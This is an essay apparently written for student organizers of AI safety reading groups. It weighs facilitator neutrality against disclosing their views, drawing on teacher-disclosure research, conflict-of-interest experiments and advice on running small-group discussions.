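Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, argues that attempting neutrality is the greater danger. He studied teachers during the 2008 US presidential election, and all four who refused to name their candidate gave away their leanings. One regularly showed Barack Obama's speeches without offering a Republican reply. During the 2012 election Journell watched another "neutral" teacher, who privately told him he was voting for Obama and regularly favoured Obama's policies in class.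 Only 11 of the teacher's 26 honors students identified his choice from things he had said. Eight others guessed Obama but couldn't explain why or relied on the teacher's background, four thought he had voted for Mitt Romney, and three had no idea. Journell worries that students who miss the leaning will take the teacher's opinions for facts.

Two teachers in the 2008 study did disclose their political views. Mr. Ryan, a conservative with a mostly pro-Obama class, gave his opinions but made sure that students' views got equal weight. Mr. Leander supported Obama and called Republicans everything from "narrow-minded" to "evil". Surveys before and after showed that students did not move towards either teacher's views, and a conservative student said that Mr. Leander had made him "more of a Republican". Journell concludes that students can resist a teacher's bias more easily when they can see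 it.

That is a small number of classrooms, and a vote for president is hard for any teacher to change. Someone new to AI risk also can't correct for filtered evidence just by knowing which way the facilitator leans. Still, Journell makes a good case against leaving opinions unspoken. If a facilitator can't help revealing a view, participants are better off hearing it stated once, clearly, as the facilitator's own.

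Committed impartiality therefore looks like the better default for a campus group. Its main drawback is that participants may think less for themselves once they know the leader's answer, so it matters when the leader shares it and what question the group is discussing.

### Which questions are open

A facilitator doesn't have to treat every question as equally open, because disagreement alone doesn't make a question open. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but a history teacher who presented this as a live debate would be misleading the class.

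Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, proposed the epistemic criterion to decide such cases. Under this criterion, teachers should teach a matter nondirectively if, and only if, people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason", according to the notice for a seminar he gave in Hong Kong, EdUHK's *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025). A teacher who teaches directively intends to guide pupils to a correct answer, while one who teaches nondirectively withholds that guidance and presents the possible answers as impartially as they can. Hand has defended the criterion since 2008, most recently in *Revisited* (2025).

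Hand argues that teachers should promote a belief only when the evidence decisively supports it, and that they should promote it then. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects his arguments for both parts of this rule. Hand argues that if a teacher declines to endorse a belief that is decisively supported, pupils will conclude that evidence doesn't settle things. Tillson replies, following Warnick and Smith, that pupils may think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Hand also argues that a teacher could persuade pupils of a less certain belief only by non-rational means, which would be indoctrination. Tillson replies that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade someone of it honestly.

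Tillson keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed has serious consequences. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. If only doctors knew this, and one of them excused not telling a dying smoker by saying the smoker had never asked, we would blame the doctor. People who know something momentous have a duty to spread it, and many AI safety organizers feel they have this duty about AI risk.

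But Tillson's duty applies to what people *know*, and he thinks a teacher who isn't an expert needs expert consensus before teaching something as known. High stakes make it more important to tell students about a question, but also worse to give them false confidence about the answer. Christianity would matter enormously to a child if it were true, but Tillson still doesn't think a teacher may present it as known.

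Applying the criterion to AI safety means separating three claims that organizers often run together.

Whether a facilitator should treat the claim "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" as settled depends on what "could" means. If it means only that nobody has ruled a catastrophe out, the claim is hard to reasonably deny, and the facilitator can treat it as settled. If it means that the risk is large enough to justify strict laws or a change of career, informed people do deny it, and the facilitator should leave it open. Accepting the first claim in week one doesn't commit a participant to the second in week five. Facilitators can help keep the two separate by asking for a rough probability whenever somebody says "could".

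Whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe is an open question on Hand's criterion. Researchers give very different probabilities, and their estimates depend on disputed assumptions about how future systems will behave and how people will respond. A facilitator may have good reasons for thinking catastrophe likely and may say so. Tillson compares the claim that dinosaurs existed with the claim that an asteroid killed them. A teacher might reasonably believe both, but shouldn't present them with the same confidence.

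One objection to the criterion is that experts can disagree about something true. Tillson concedes that early supporters of Darwin may have known he was right while others still rejected him. If the people most worried about AI are in that position, an organizer who follows the criterion will treat as open a question that somebody has already answered, which is a real drawback. But an undergraduate organizer has no reliable way to tell whether they are like an early Darwinian or like an early enthusiast for a theory that failed, and a discussion among beginners won't tell them. Tillson observes that if a class talks itself into doubting special relativity, the physics was probably too difficult for them. Similarly, if everyone in a fellowship ends up alarmed about AI, or relieved, their agreement is little evidence about AI itself.

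Whether a particular student should work on AI safety depends on her abilities, her other plans, who relies on her and what else she could do. She usually knows more about these than the facilitator does, and she could accept that catastrophe is likely and still reasonably decide against the career. The facilitator can state facts about vacancies and required skills, but whether she should apply is an open question, and the facilitator has less standing to answer it than to answer questions about AI.

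Hess and McAvoy instead use a "politically authentic" criterion, under which a teacher should present a political issue as open if it has traction in real decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. This criterion suits a session on AI policy, where students need practice with arguments that legislators are having. It is less helpful for questions about probabilities, which no legislature can settle, and it was not meant to guide an individual's career choice.

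Warnick and Smith, who criticize the criterion, recommend "soft-directive" teaching as a middle way between guiding students to an answer and withholding one. The teacher endorses a position, gives reasons and invites students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson accepts this in some cases but worries about sustained advocacy and about the word "we" in "here is what we believe". In a club, saying "we" in this way can easily become narrative syncing.

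For an hour and a half a week, participants rely on a facilitator much as they would on a teacher, because the facilitator sets readings, leads a syllabus and knows more than most people in the room. An organizer might still object that none of this applies to them because they aren't teachers, and the philosophers don't quite settle that question. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter*, defends the view that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching, and Tillson admits that he is much less sure how far the criterion applies beyond teaching.

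### The organizers' own debate

Effective altruism groups, from which many AI safety groups grew, have argued about the same choice. In 2022 the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student organizers, was running a start-up programme that 97 universities had just applied to join. McCurdy's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* sets out the team's initial guidance, including "You are not a teacher. You are a fellow explorer." The team advised organizers to admit when they don't know an answer, to empower talented people rather than "evangelize or persuade", and to accept that some people will reject the ideas and leave.

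McCurdy's advice is less neutral than it sounds. One of her arguments for honesty is that it attracts better people. She also tells organizers to give most of their attention to members who are willing to take significant action based on effective altruist ideas, and to spend their time in proportion to impact. An organizer who follows this advice as a "fellow explorer" is also deciding who is worth exploring with, and can reward agreement without evangelizing.

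A commenter on McCurdy's advice had the opposite complaint, that organizers were already too humble. Newcomers who ask "what about X?" often want to know what effective altruists think about X, and there may be a clear answer. Replying that the movement respects many values would be vaguer and less honest. The commenter didn't claim much experience, but the point is good and compatible with impartiality. A facilitator can say firmly that most researchers in the field worry about deceptive systems, which participants can check, and still treat whether the worry is justified as an open question. This becomes a problem only if the group starts treating the field's opinion as fact without noticing.

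Others defend persuasion as ordinary good communication. One organizer complained that some groups hid their concern about AI behind less "weird" causes and brought it up once newcomers trusted them. Another replied that public health officials and politicians also have to think about how to get ideas across. This organizer said that "I believe there's a decent chance AI could kill us all" and "I believe that we aren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough" express a similar idea but get different reactions. One reason for the different reactions is that the sentences make different claims. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree with the milder one. If a facilitator believes the stronger claim but states the milder one, a participant who agrees still doesn't know what the facilitator believes.

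The organizer who complained was wary of changing what they said until people did what they wanted, and preferred to state their beliefs and find out where the other person disagreed. A third, more pragmatic organizer left animal welfare out of first conversations because it put the most people off, and wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving up a method that clearly raised attendance. Nobody in the exchange had such evidence. Asking for it is fair, but attendance figures are a poor guide here because people who dislike being managed tend to leave without saying why. In a more recent discussion, a communications professional made the related argument that there is no point in giving newcomers an accurate picture of the movement, "warts and all", because they don't care about it yet. That might be acceptable for a leaflet, but participants who have signed up for weeks of discussion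 have shown that they care.

Mikhail Samin teaches persuasion openly, which removes much of the objection. In *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, a guide to one-to-one conversations, he insists that speakers be honest by using valid arguments and real facts, admitting uncertainty, and retracting anything that turns out to be not quite right. He also tells them to find out what the other person is missing, listen closely, and explain only what that person wants to learn. Samin argues that people worried about AI can win only by telling the truth, because the other side has more money to spend on misleading arguments.

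A facilitator could learn a lot from this about listening. But Samin assumes that a smart person who doesn't think AI is likely to kill everyone must be missing some fact or inference. He tells speakers to consider whether they have misjudged the other person or chosen the wrong words, but not whether they are wrong about AI. This is directive teaching in Hand's sense, because the conclusion is fixed in advance even though the methods are honest. That is fine between two people who both know that one is making a case. In a fellowship that promises open discussion, though, a participant would reasonably assume that the facilitator might also change their mind.

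### The argument from urgency

All of this takes time, and some people think there is very little left. Rodriguez makes this case in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, a late-2026 podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. When people used to ask her whether they should switch to AI safety, she would say something like "Yeah, maybe", because she wasn't sure how hard to push and many of them were already saving lives. She says she won't hedge any more. She asks listeners who could do the work to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

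Rodriguez argues that AI companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, which could speed up progress dramatically as soon as 2027. Within 12 to 18 months, that could lead to systems that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be switched off. She adds that influential people are listening, money is available, and organizations can't find enough of the right staff. Anyone who leaves other important work can return to it later if things go well. Rodriguez admits that such predictions are hard and that there might be more time, but she thinks a fair chance that 2027 is the last useful year might be enough reason to switch.

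On those assumptions, it is easy to calculate how much time a delay wastes. Rodriguez borrows an example from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios with little time left. If a person has a year and needs three months to switch, nine useful months remain, and waiting one month wastes more than a tenth of them. By the same arithmetic, an eight-week fellowship that a student finishes before doing anything else uses up about a fifth of them. An organizer who believes this could reasonably ask whether spending six weeks asking students what they think is worth the time, and whether politely declining to give advice is just a way of avoiding an awkward conversation.

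That is a serious argument for advocacy, and Rodriguez makes it in an appropriate setting. She speaks under her own name, states her conclusion in the title, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of her organization's biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends. Her audience already thinks that superintelligence may be a year or two away, and many of them have listened for years and built up relevant skills. Anyone listening can tell that the episode is advocacy rather than an open discussion of whether AI is dangerous.

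A first-year student in week three of a fellowship, by contrast, came to find out whether the premise is true, so an argument that assumes it won't help her decide. The timeline also makes her a less obvious recruit. Rodriguez says that organizations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and that many people drop out once they see how much a switch involves. If there are only 12 to 18 months left, an organizer in a hurry would do better to approach a graduate student or an experienced professional. Some students could still help quickly, for example by campaigning, but short timelines strengthen the case for recruiting people who are ready more than the case for pressing undecided people.

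Urgency is a weak justification for quietly steering a discussion, even when humanity's survival may be at stake, because anyone convinced of a great danger could use it, including people who are wrong. A missionary who expects the end of the world, for example, believes at least as much is at stake. Participants can't tell from the strength of a facilitator's conviction whether it is justified, and the open discussion was supposed to help them judge that. Hidden steering is also more persuasive than honest advocacy only if participants wrongly believe they are hearing both sides, so it loses that advantage with anyone who finds out.

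An organizer who agrees with Rodriguez can therefore advocate as hard as they like at an event whose title makes the advocacy clear, such as a talk on why students should apply for AI safety jobs this term. They don't need to pretend to be calm in the fellowship either. "I think we may have only a year or two, and I've changed my own plans because of it" is a declared opinion, and hiding it would mislead participants about the person leading them. After stating it, the facilitator has to give the best reasons for thinking otherwise and let the student decide what to do next. Some students who come to the discussion will skip the talk, which could matter if Rodriguez is right about 2027. Inviting everyone to both would reduce the number who miss it.

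## Telling students what the group is for before they join

It is most useful for students to learn a facilitator's opinion before they sign up, when they can still say no without explaining themselves to anyone. If the facilitator waits until the second week to declare it, participants have already turned down other plans, eaten a couple of free dinners and started to make friends, so leaving is awkward.

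Students need to know which risks the group focuses on, whether it hopes members will go on to work on them, who funds the group, what the organizers record about participants, and what they do with applications. Organizers can explain each of these in about a sentence.

Knowing the group's career aim helps students weigh the organizers' advice, and it's fair to also tell them what usually happens to participants. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), about 50 people took part in the AI safety group's programmes in its first academic year. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that about seven former participants now work in the field. They also note that openings, especially paid ones, are very competitive, which students should hear when they are invited to join.

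Open Philanthropy supported the UBC group, and most of the budget went on food. The dinners were basic, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, but most clubs there have very little money. The founders, Lucy and Josh, recommend advertising free food because students love it. A poster that advertises the dinner can also name the funder. The founders also advise keeping a list of everyone who expresses interest, and they collected around 100 names from stalls at two club fairs. Students who leave an email address at a stall probably expect a newsletter, but may not expect an organizer to look them up later as possible recruits.

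### The organizers' poll

At an August 2024 workshop, around 15 AI safety organizers voted on 21 claims about running a group. Nine agreed that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk, and 0.5 disagreed. (The tallies include several half votes, presumably from people who were torn.) Only 3.5 agreed that outreach should be "as truthful as possible", including being "doomy" (pessimistic about humanity's chances), and 8 disagreed.

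Most of these organizers voted no, but the claim combined two questions, so they were not necessarily voting against honesty. An organizer who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could vote no because sounding doomy would misrepresent what they believe. Others may have wanted to state the risk calmly, or thought that "as truthful as possible" would require them to advertise every grim forecast. Some may have meant that gloomy truths put students off and should wait. Only this last group, who wanted to protect sign-ups, was voting to hold back something a student would want to know, and the tally doesn't distinguish them from the others.

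The sample is also tiny, and it wasn't random. Organizers who travel to a workshop are probably keener and better connected than most. Even if the 11.5 votes had come from a random sample, the share of all organizers who agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 59%.

The people polled hadn't settled the matter. Eight wanted to discuss the claim about truthfulness, more than wanted to discuss almost any other. Nine of about 15 people wanted to name catastrophic risk and eight rejected the claim about being doomy, so at least a couple must have done both. These views are consistent because a group can say what it is about without trying to frighten anyone.

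In their published conclusions, the organizers said that groups should be upfront about their focus but had a lot of latitude in how to word it. They gave "existential risks", "global catastrophic risks" and "risks from advanced AI" as options. "Risks from advanced AI" is too vague on its own, because it would describe a seminar on deepfakes equally well.

A better poll would ask separately whether a group's advertising may omit something that would change a student's decision to come, and whether an organizer who expects a catastrophe should say so on the poster. The answer to the first question should be no. The second is more open to disagreement, as long as students can find out the organizers' views before they commit to anything.

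### What selection does to candour

The same organizers voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory fellowships. They thought this raised cohort quality if enough people applied, though they preferred a threshold for skill and motivation to a fixed acceptance rate. They also liked applications that take 15 minutes or more, even for a group that accepts nearly everyone, because the effort deters people who would later drop out. They voted 9 to 3 against selecting for talent over motivation.

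These preferences are sensible for a group that has few facilitators and loses many participants partway through, but selecting for motivation gives applicants a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose a student thinks the danger is probably overblown and wants to find out whether she's right. The form asks why she is interested in AI safety, and she knows that most applicants will be turned down, so she is unlikely to mention her doubts. If she writes that she is deeply worried, she arrives at the first session having claimed a concern she doesn't have, and the discussion leader may have read that claim. Organizers who read many such forms then overestimate how worried students are.

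Disclosure can make this worse, because a group that states its views clearly also tells applicants what to write. Nobody seems to have measured how often applicants tailor their answers this way. Organizers can easily address the problem without hiding the group's views by asking about things that don't depend on agreement, such as free evenings, technical background, or a claim about AI that the applicant doubts and why. They can also say on the form that doubts won't count against anyone, provided that this is true.

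At UBC, the founders accepted 32 of 58 applicants in the first term and also used the form to sort them into four groups by availability and rough technical knowledge. Most students would expect that, but fewer would expect organizers to reread their answers months later when deciding whom to recommend for a project or a trip. A group that does this should say so on the form.

### How broadly to describe the subject

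The founders at UBC began with a wide definition of AI safety that included extinction and other catastrophes as well as bias, misinformation and deepfakes. The definition reflected the sincere worries of their leadership team, which ranged from extinction to autonomous warfare to deepfakes, though they emphasised catastrophic risks. They hadn't expected people focused on extinction to be consistently outnumbered. Most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which led to what the founders call a "tug-of-war" over topics. The group later narrowed its programmes to extreme risks, and Lucy and Josh aren't sure how well members received the change.

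It isn't obvious that the members did anything wrong. They joined a group that said it cared about bias, and they wanted to discuss bias. The founders intended something else, which the broad definition didn't convey.

Lucy and Josh now advise organizers to decide which risks their group will focus on. That seems right, and doing so would have spared both sides some frustration. They also suggest that a group that wants to focus on catastrophic risk should start small, make that focus part of its culture, and only then expand. A small group with a clear subject is easier to run, but if the culture includes an expected answer as well as a subject, newcomers will meet a consensus they had no part in forming. Organizers can choose the topic in advance and still leave open how dangerous AI is.

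An organizer who had recently helped start a group at the University of Buenos Aires described a different approach. At first, the organizers didn't emphasize catastrophic risk much. They presented the course as an exploration of AI's risks and its transformative effects on society, and gradually introduced the heavier topics through the readings. One regular attendee, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that AI safety was much bigger than she expected. The organizer described this as a success, and the professor may well agree.

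Starting with familiar problems can be good teaching, because people understand a system that discriminates more easily than one that resists being switched off. But the organizers knew where the readings led, and the participants apparently didn't. Being vague gained the organizers nothing if the professor would have come anyway, and if she would have stayed away, they got several evenings of her time by leaving out something that mattered to her. The story also comes from someone who naturally remembers the people who kept coming, and participants who felt misled may have stopped attending.

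A broad description caused different problems in the two groups. At UBC, members took it literally and steered the discussions towards present-day harms, while in Buenos Aires the syllabus moved participants towards a subject they hadn't signed up for. Publishing the full reading list in advance would have helped in both places, and a facilitator could still begin with the topic of bias. The Buenos Aires organizer did say that the group should have made a page with all the details and answers to common questions earlier, though for more practical reasons.

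### Scripts and contact records

Some students are uneasy less about the subject than about how organizers treat them. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critic who slowly came to support effective altruism complains that student organizers introduced people to it by reading from scripts and recorded details of conversations, without asking, in a contact database like those salespeople use to track customers. One of the critic's friends said he would "run far" from a group whose members tried to persuade him with a speech someone else had written. The critic had been put off at university by an offer of a walk with a committee member who would give career advice.

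This account comes from one person and a few friends, and other people's reactions to the records varied. One person thought them quite normal, having seen fraternities and sororities track who attends which event, and student publications track who has written enough articles to join the staff. Another first thought that every group obviously needs a database, then realised that they would have found one a bit creepy in the student society they knew best, which was mostly friends with a shared interest. They still favoured keeping records, because student groups lose their leaders every few years and a new committee otherwise starts with nothing.

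One response to the unease was to keep the scripts and the records but be open about them. An outsider to campus organizing proposed telling the audience that many groups give the same introductory talk because it explains the ideas well and makes sure nobody forgets the caveats. Before taking notes on a conversation, an organizer would ask permission and say that other organizers would see them. If the early dinners cover the less strange ideas, the organizer would say so and explain that stranger ones come later. The outsider called this a quick trick that would improve matters without solving everything, and thought it takes some social skill to do well.

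The proposal is good, partly because an organizer who is embarrassed to say one of these sentences learns that something may be wrong with the practice it describes. But the exact wording matters. A community builder who works outside student groups described offering to connect a person with others in the group and asking to take a few notes for that purpose. The builder deliberately avoids asking, "Can we put you in our database?" The friendlier question is accurate but incomplete, and a student could agree to it without realising that next year's committee will still have the notes.

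Organizers should also separate facts from judgements in their notes on students. Few students will mind a record that they attended four sessions and asked to hear about policy internships. They are more likely to mind a note like "Very sharp, still sceptical, worth a coffee", because it may affect which opportunities they hear about and they can't correct it. Telling students that they can read their entries and have them deleted would solve much of the problem, since most organizers would then stop writing things they wouldn't want the student to see.

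### When disclosure backfires

Experiments on conflicts of interest give some reason to doubt that openness is enough. In the best-known one, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than advisers who did not. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, contains the full figures.

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars and earned more the closer they got. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion for each jar's value.

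In one version of the experiment, advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those two the experimenters disclosed this to the estimator in large type under the advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
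|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. Estimators who read the warning moved further from the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their typical error was larger, although their average guess was almost perfect because guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

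People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes helped them by accident. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. A later replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. It found that disclosure had little or no effect on how advisees responded, but the combined results of the two studies suggested that disclosure left advisees financially worse off.

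*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel that biased advice is acceptable once the person has been warned. The second seems more likely in a student group. An organizer who has written "we hope some of you will work on this" on the sign-up page may feel free to push harder in week four, since everyone knew what they were joining.

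Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes another experiment, in which an adviser recommended one of two dice, each with its own set of prizes. Some advisers would win something only if the other person chose the clearly worse die. Among people who received the bad recommendation, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing now meant implying that the adviser was corrupt or openly declining to help the adviser.

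*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people worry that rejecting the advice will look like distrust, even when the conflict isn't financial. An organizer might tell a student over coffee, "Getting people into AI safety matters more to me than anything else," and then suggest a programme. The student would then know about the organizer's stake, but would also know that saying no will disappoint a friend.

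Loewenstein and colleagues found that people were less likely to take the bad advice if they had time to think before choosing, if they chose in private, or if someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict of interest. A group can easily provide the first two conditions by putting its notice on a web page that students read at home before applying. That is better than explaining it at a club-fair stall while an organizer holds out the sign-up sheet.

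The advisers in the experiments were anonymous strangers who gained from a specific wrong answer, whereas most fellowship organizers sincerely want participants to reach the truth and think they know roughly what it is. Sincerity doesn't remove the problem, because a student can't easily work out how much to discount a sincere organizer's advice. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that when disclosure works well in the laboratory, it is often because the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

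The other, more encouraging difference is that students can leave. People in the coin-jar study couldn't, so they could use the warning only to adjust a number. A student who wanted to learn about deepfakes and reads that a course is about extinction can choose not to take it. The experiments are evidence against treating the notice as permission to steer the students who stay, but not against giving students that choice.

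Disclosure can also change what organizers choose to do. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure made their advice worse, as before. In a second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the other person guessed accurately or $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 deal, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. Of the people they advised, 35% guessed right with disclosure and 14% without it.

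An organizer who fears a catastrophe can't simply stop caring what students do, so disclosing that concern won't make it go away. But keeping secret notes on participants and judging them all term by their application essays are optional. If a group doesn't want to disclose either practice on its sign-up page, it can end the practice and truthfully say that it doesn't do it.

### A model notice

The notice below is for a group that Kairos funds. Organizers should change any sentence that isn't true of their own group. In particular, a group that looks for promising members during the course has to say so, and say what it looks for.

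> This eight-week course asks whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. We'll spend little time on bias or deepfakes. Most of us think the danger is serious and hope some participants will work on it, but you don't have to agree or want a career in it. Kairos pays for dinner. We record attendance and take other notes only with your permission, and you can read or delete yours. We use applications only to choose participants and form groups, and doubts won't count against you.

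## Leading a session without steering its conclusion

Students can read on the sign-up page what the organizers hope for, but the facilitator still has to get about six people through an argument about human extinction in one evening. That means choosing the texts, deciding who speaks next and interrupting anyone who has talked for five minutes. A facilitator can do all of this firmly and still leave the conclusion to the participants.

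### Directing the process and directing the outcome

Randall Peterson (1997), in *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making Can Be Both Virtue and Vice*, distinguished two aspects of directive leadership. Outcome directiveness is how far a leader advocates a favoured solution, and process directiveness is how far the leader regulates the way the group reaches its decision. Peterson found that process directiveness strongly predicted the quality of both the group's discussion and its results. Outcome directiveness had fewer and less consistent links with group performance, and he concluded that standard advice on decision making exaggerated the possible harm of leaders advocating a solution.

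Some readers have drawn a stronger lesson from Peterson's research. *Directive Leadership*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, calls outcome directiveness "far less effective" and doesn't mention that Peterson thought people worried about it too much. His research supports running a session firmly, but it gives facilitators little reason to withhold their opinions entirely.

Better evidence supports giving the opinion late. In a laboratory experiment in *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own preferred solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster than other groups. They also showed more symptoms of groupthink, in which people seek agreement so eagerly that they suppress dissent. The results only partly supported the experiment's hypothesis, and the groups had to reach a joint decision, which fellowship groups don't have to do. Still, discussing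 fewer facts would be a problem in a course meant to introduce people to a subject.

Decisions about process can also steer a conclusion. If a facilitator gives an objection two minutes and the reply ten, participants will probably remember the reply. The best protection is to set the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. Chris, who leads biosecurity courses for BlueDot Impact, recommends explaining such choices in the first session. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Chris raises a hand to signal that they have about two more sentences or 30 seconds. If that fails, Chris summarises the point and moves on. In Chris's experience, participants accept rules like this more readily if they know the aim is to help them learn as much as possible. The facilitator also has to apply the rule to someone making the facilitator's favourite argument very well.

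### Before anyone speaks

The plan below is for a two-hour session in which six participants discuss one claim, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a billion people by 2050. The steps come from several sources, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence in an AI safety group.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | Everyone reads two short texts, one from each side |
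| 5 | First private written vote |
| 10 | Participants summarise both arguments |
| 40 | Discussion, with at least half the time on the best objection |
| 10 | The facilitator's view, if given, and questions about it |
| 5 | Second private written vote |
| 10 | Close |

A group with only an hour and a half can cut the reading and the discussion to 25 minutes each.

The facilitator influences the discussion most by choosing the texts, days before the session. Including a strong opponent guards against filtered evidence, but organizers can easily choose a weak one without noticing. A critic who has plainly never read the case for AI risk makes that case look better than it is, and so does an older essay that relies on AI systems being unable to do something they can now do. Organizers who are worried about AI are also poor judges of which sceptic is most convincing, so they should ask somebody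 who is not worried, perhaps a lecturer in machine learning, to choose the text. This takes time, and participants who cover two texts in 40 minutes study neither very deeply.

Reading the text together during the session helps keep people who would otherwise only have skimmed it from deferring to others. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* recommends this, partly because people can then remember the specific points they want to raise. Chris instead asks unprepared participants to reschedule. That suits an online course with many groups, but a campus group may only have one session that week. Reading together takes a third of the evening and is hard on slow readers and people reading in a second language, so the facilitator should send the texts in advance to anyone who wants them.

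Reading the same pages can narrow a group's discussion. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews earlier experiments showing that groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows and neglect what only one member knows. One reason is that any of six people can bring up a fact all six have read, but only one can bring up a fact from her own job. People also judge shared information to be more important and accurate. A facilitator can counter this by asking early in the discussion, "What do you know about this that isn't in either text?"

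Next, each participant writes on a slip of paper a probability for the claim and the consideration most likely to make that number wrong. They label the slip with a made-up word instead of their name and reuse the word in the later vote, so that organizers can compare each person's two votes. An online form is better if the facilitator knows people's handwriting.

The private vote keeps people from adjusting their opinions to whoever speaks first. In a study Klocke describes, groups discussed what grades to give fictitious students. Members nearly always stated their preferences early, and when they agreed, they often exchanged no information. In another experiment, learning what the others preferred was enough to make a group's decisions worse. The facilitator should therefore not read out the results right away.

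Writing down a number can make people attached to it, since they tend to find information more credible when it supports what they already prefer. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no should help, because someone can move from 20% to 12% without conceding the argument. They also don't need to defend the number, because nobody else knows it.

Organizers shouldn't expect too much from procedure. In Klocke's experiment, groups that learned about these biases through an explanation and an exercise discussed more information and were less biased towards their initial preferences, but their decisions were no better. Among groups without this training, those whose members initially disagreed made better decisions.

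### Summaries and objections

The discussion begins with one participant summarising the first text's argument in a way its author would accept, and another doing the same for the second text. *Ideas for improving epistemics* also suggests this. It guards against agreement without reasons, because a person who has absorbed only the conclusion soon runs out of things to say. It also keeps the facilitator from framing the question. But a poor summary wastes time and may embarrass the person giving it. Letting people compare notes in pairs for two minutes, then asking for volunteers, is usually kinder than picking someone.

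In *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, Saeri and Noetel teach a cycle they adapted from a book on facilitation. ("EA" is effective altruism.) The facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks someone, listens, elaborates on what the person said, and summarises. Facilitators are most likely to steer without meaning to when they elaborate and summarise. If a participant says, "I guess companies would just turn it off", the facilitator might reply, "So you're hoping that companies would notice in time", which already hints at the objection that they might not. Asking "Is that what you meant?" after each summary takes a few seconds and gives the speaker a chance to correct it.

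People who agree with the facilitator need questions as well. "What would change your number?" works for someone who puts the risk at 1% and for someone who puts it at 60%, and it doesn't reveal the facilitator's view to either of them.

The group should spend at least 20 minutes on the best objection to what seems to be the majority view in the room. This guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The facilitator can take the objection from the second text or from the slips, and shouldn't be the first to answer it. If nobody has a good reply, the facilitator says so and moves on. The drawback is that some participants may go home impressed by an objection that a specialist could have answered in a minute. The facilitator can look for an answer during the week, but should bring it back as one more argument, not as the official correction.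 The 2023 critic also didn't want a "kumbaya environment" where people share bad ideas and nobody pushes back, so a weak objection should get the same hard questions as a weak argument for alarm.

### When nobody disagrees

A fellowship that attracts worried students may have nobody to make the objection. The traditional solution is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent years testing whether this works as well as real disagreement. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

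In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They considered how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant preferred less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant, and in some groups the third argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was the third person's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were the same in both cases.

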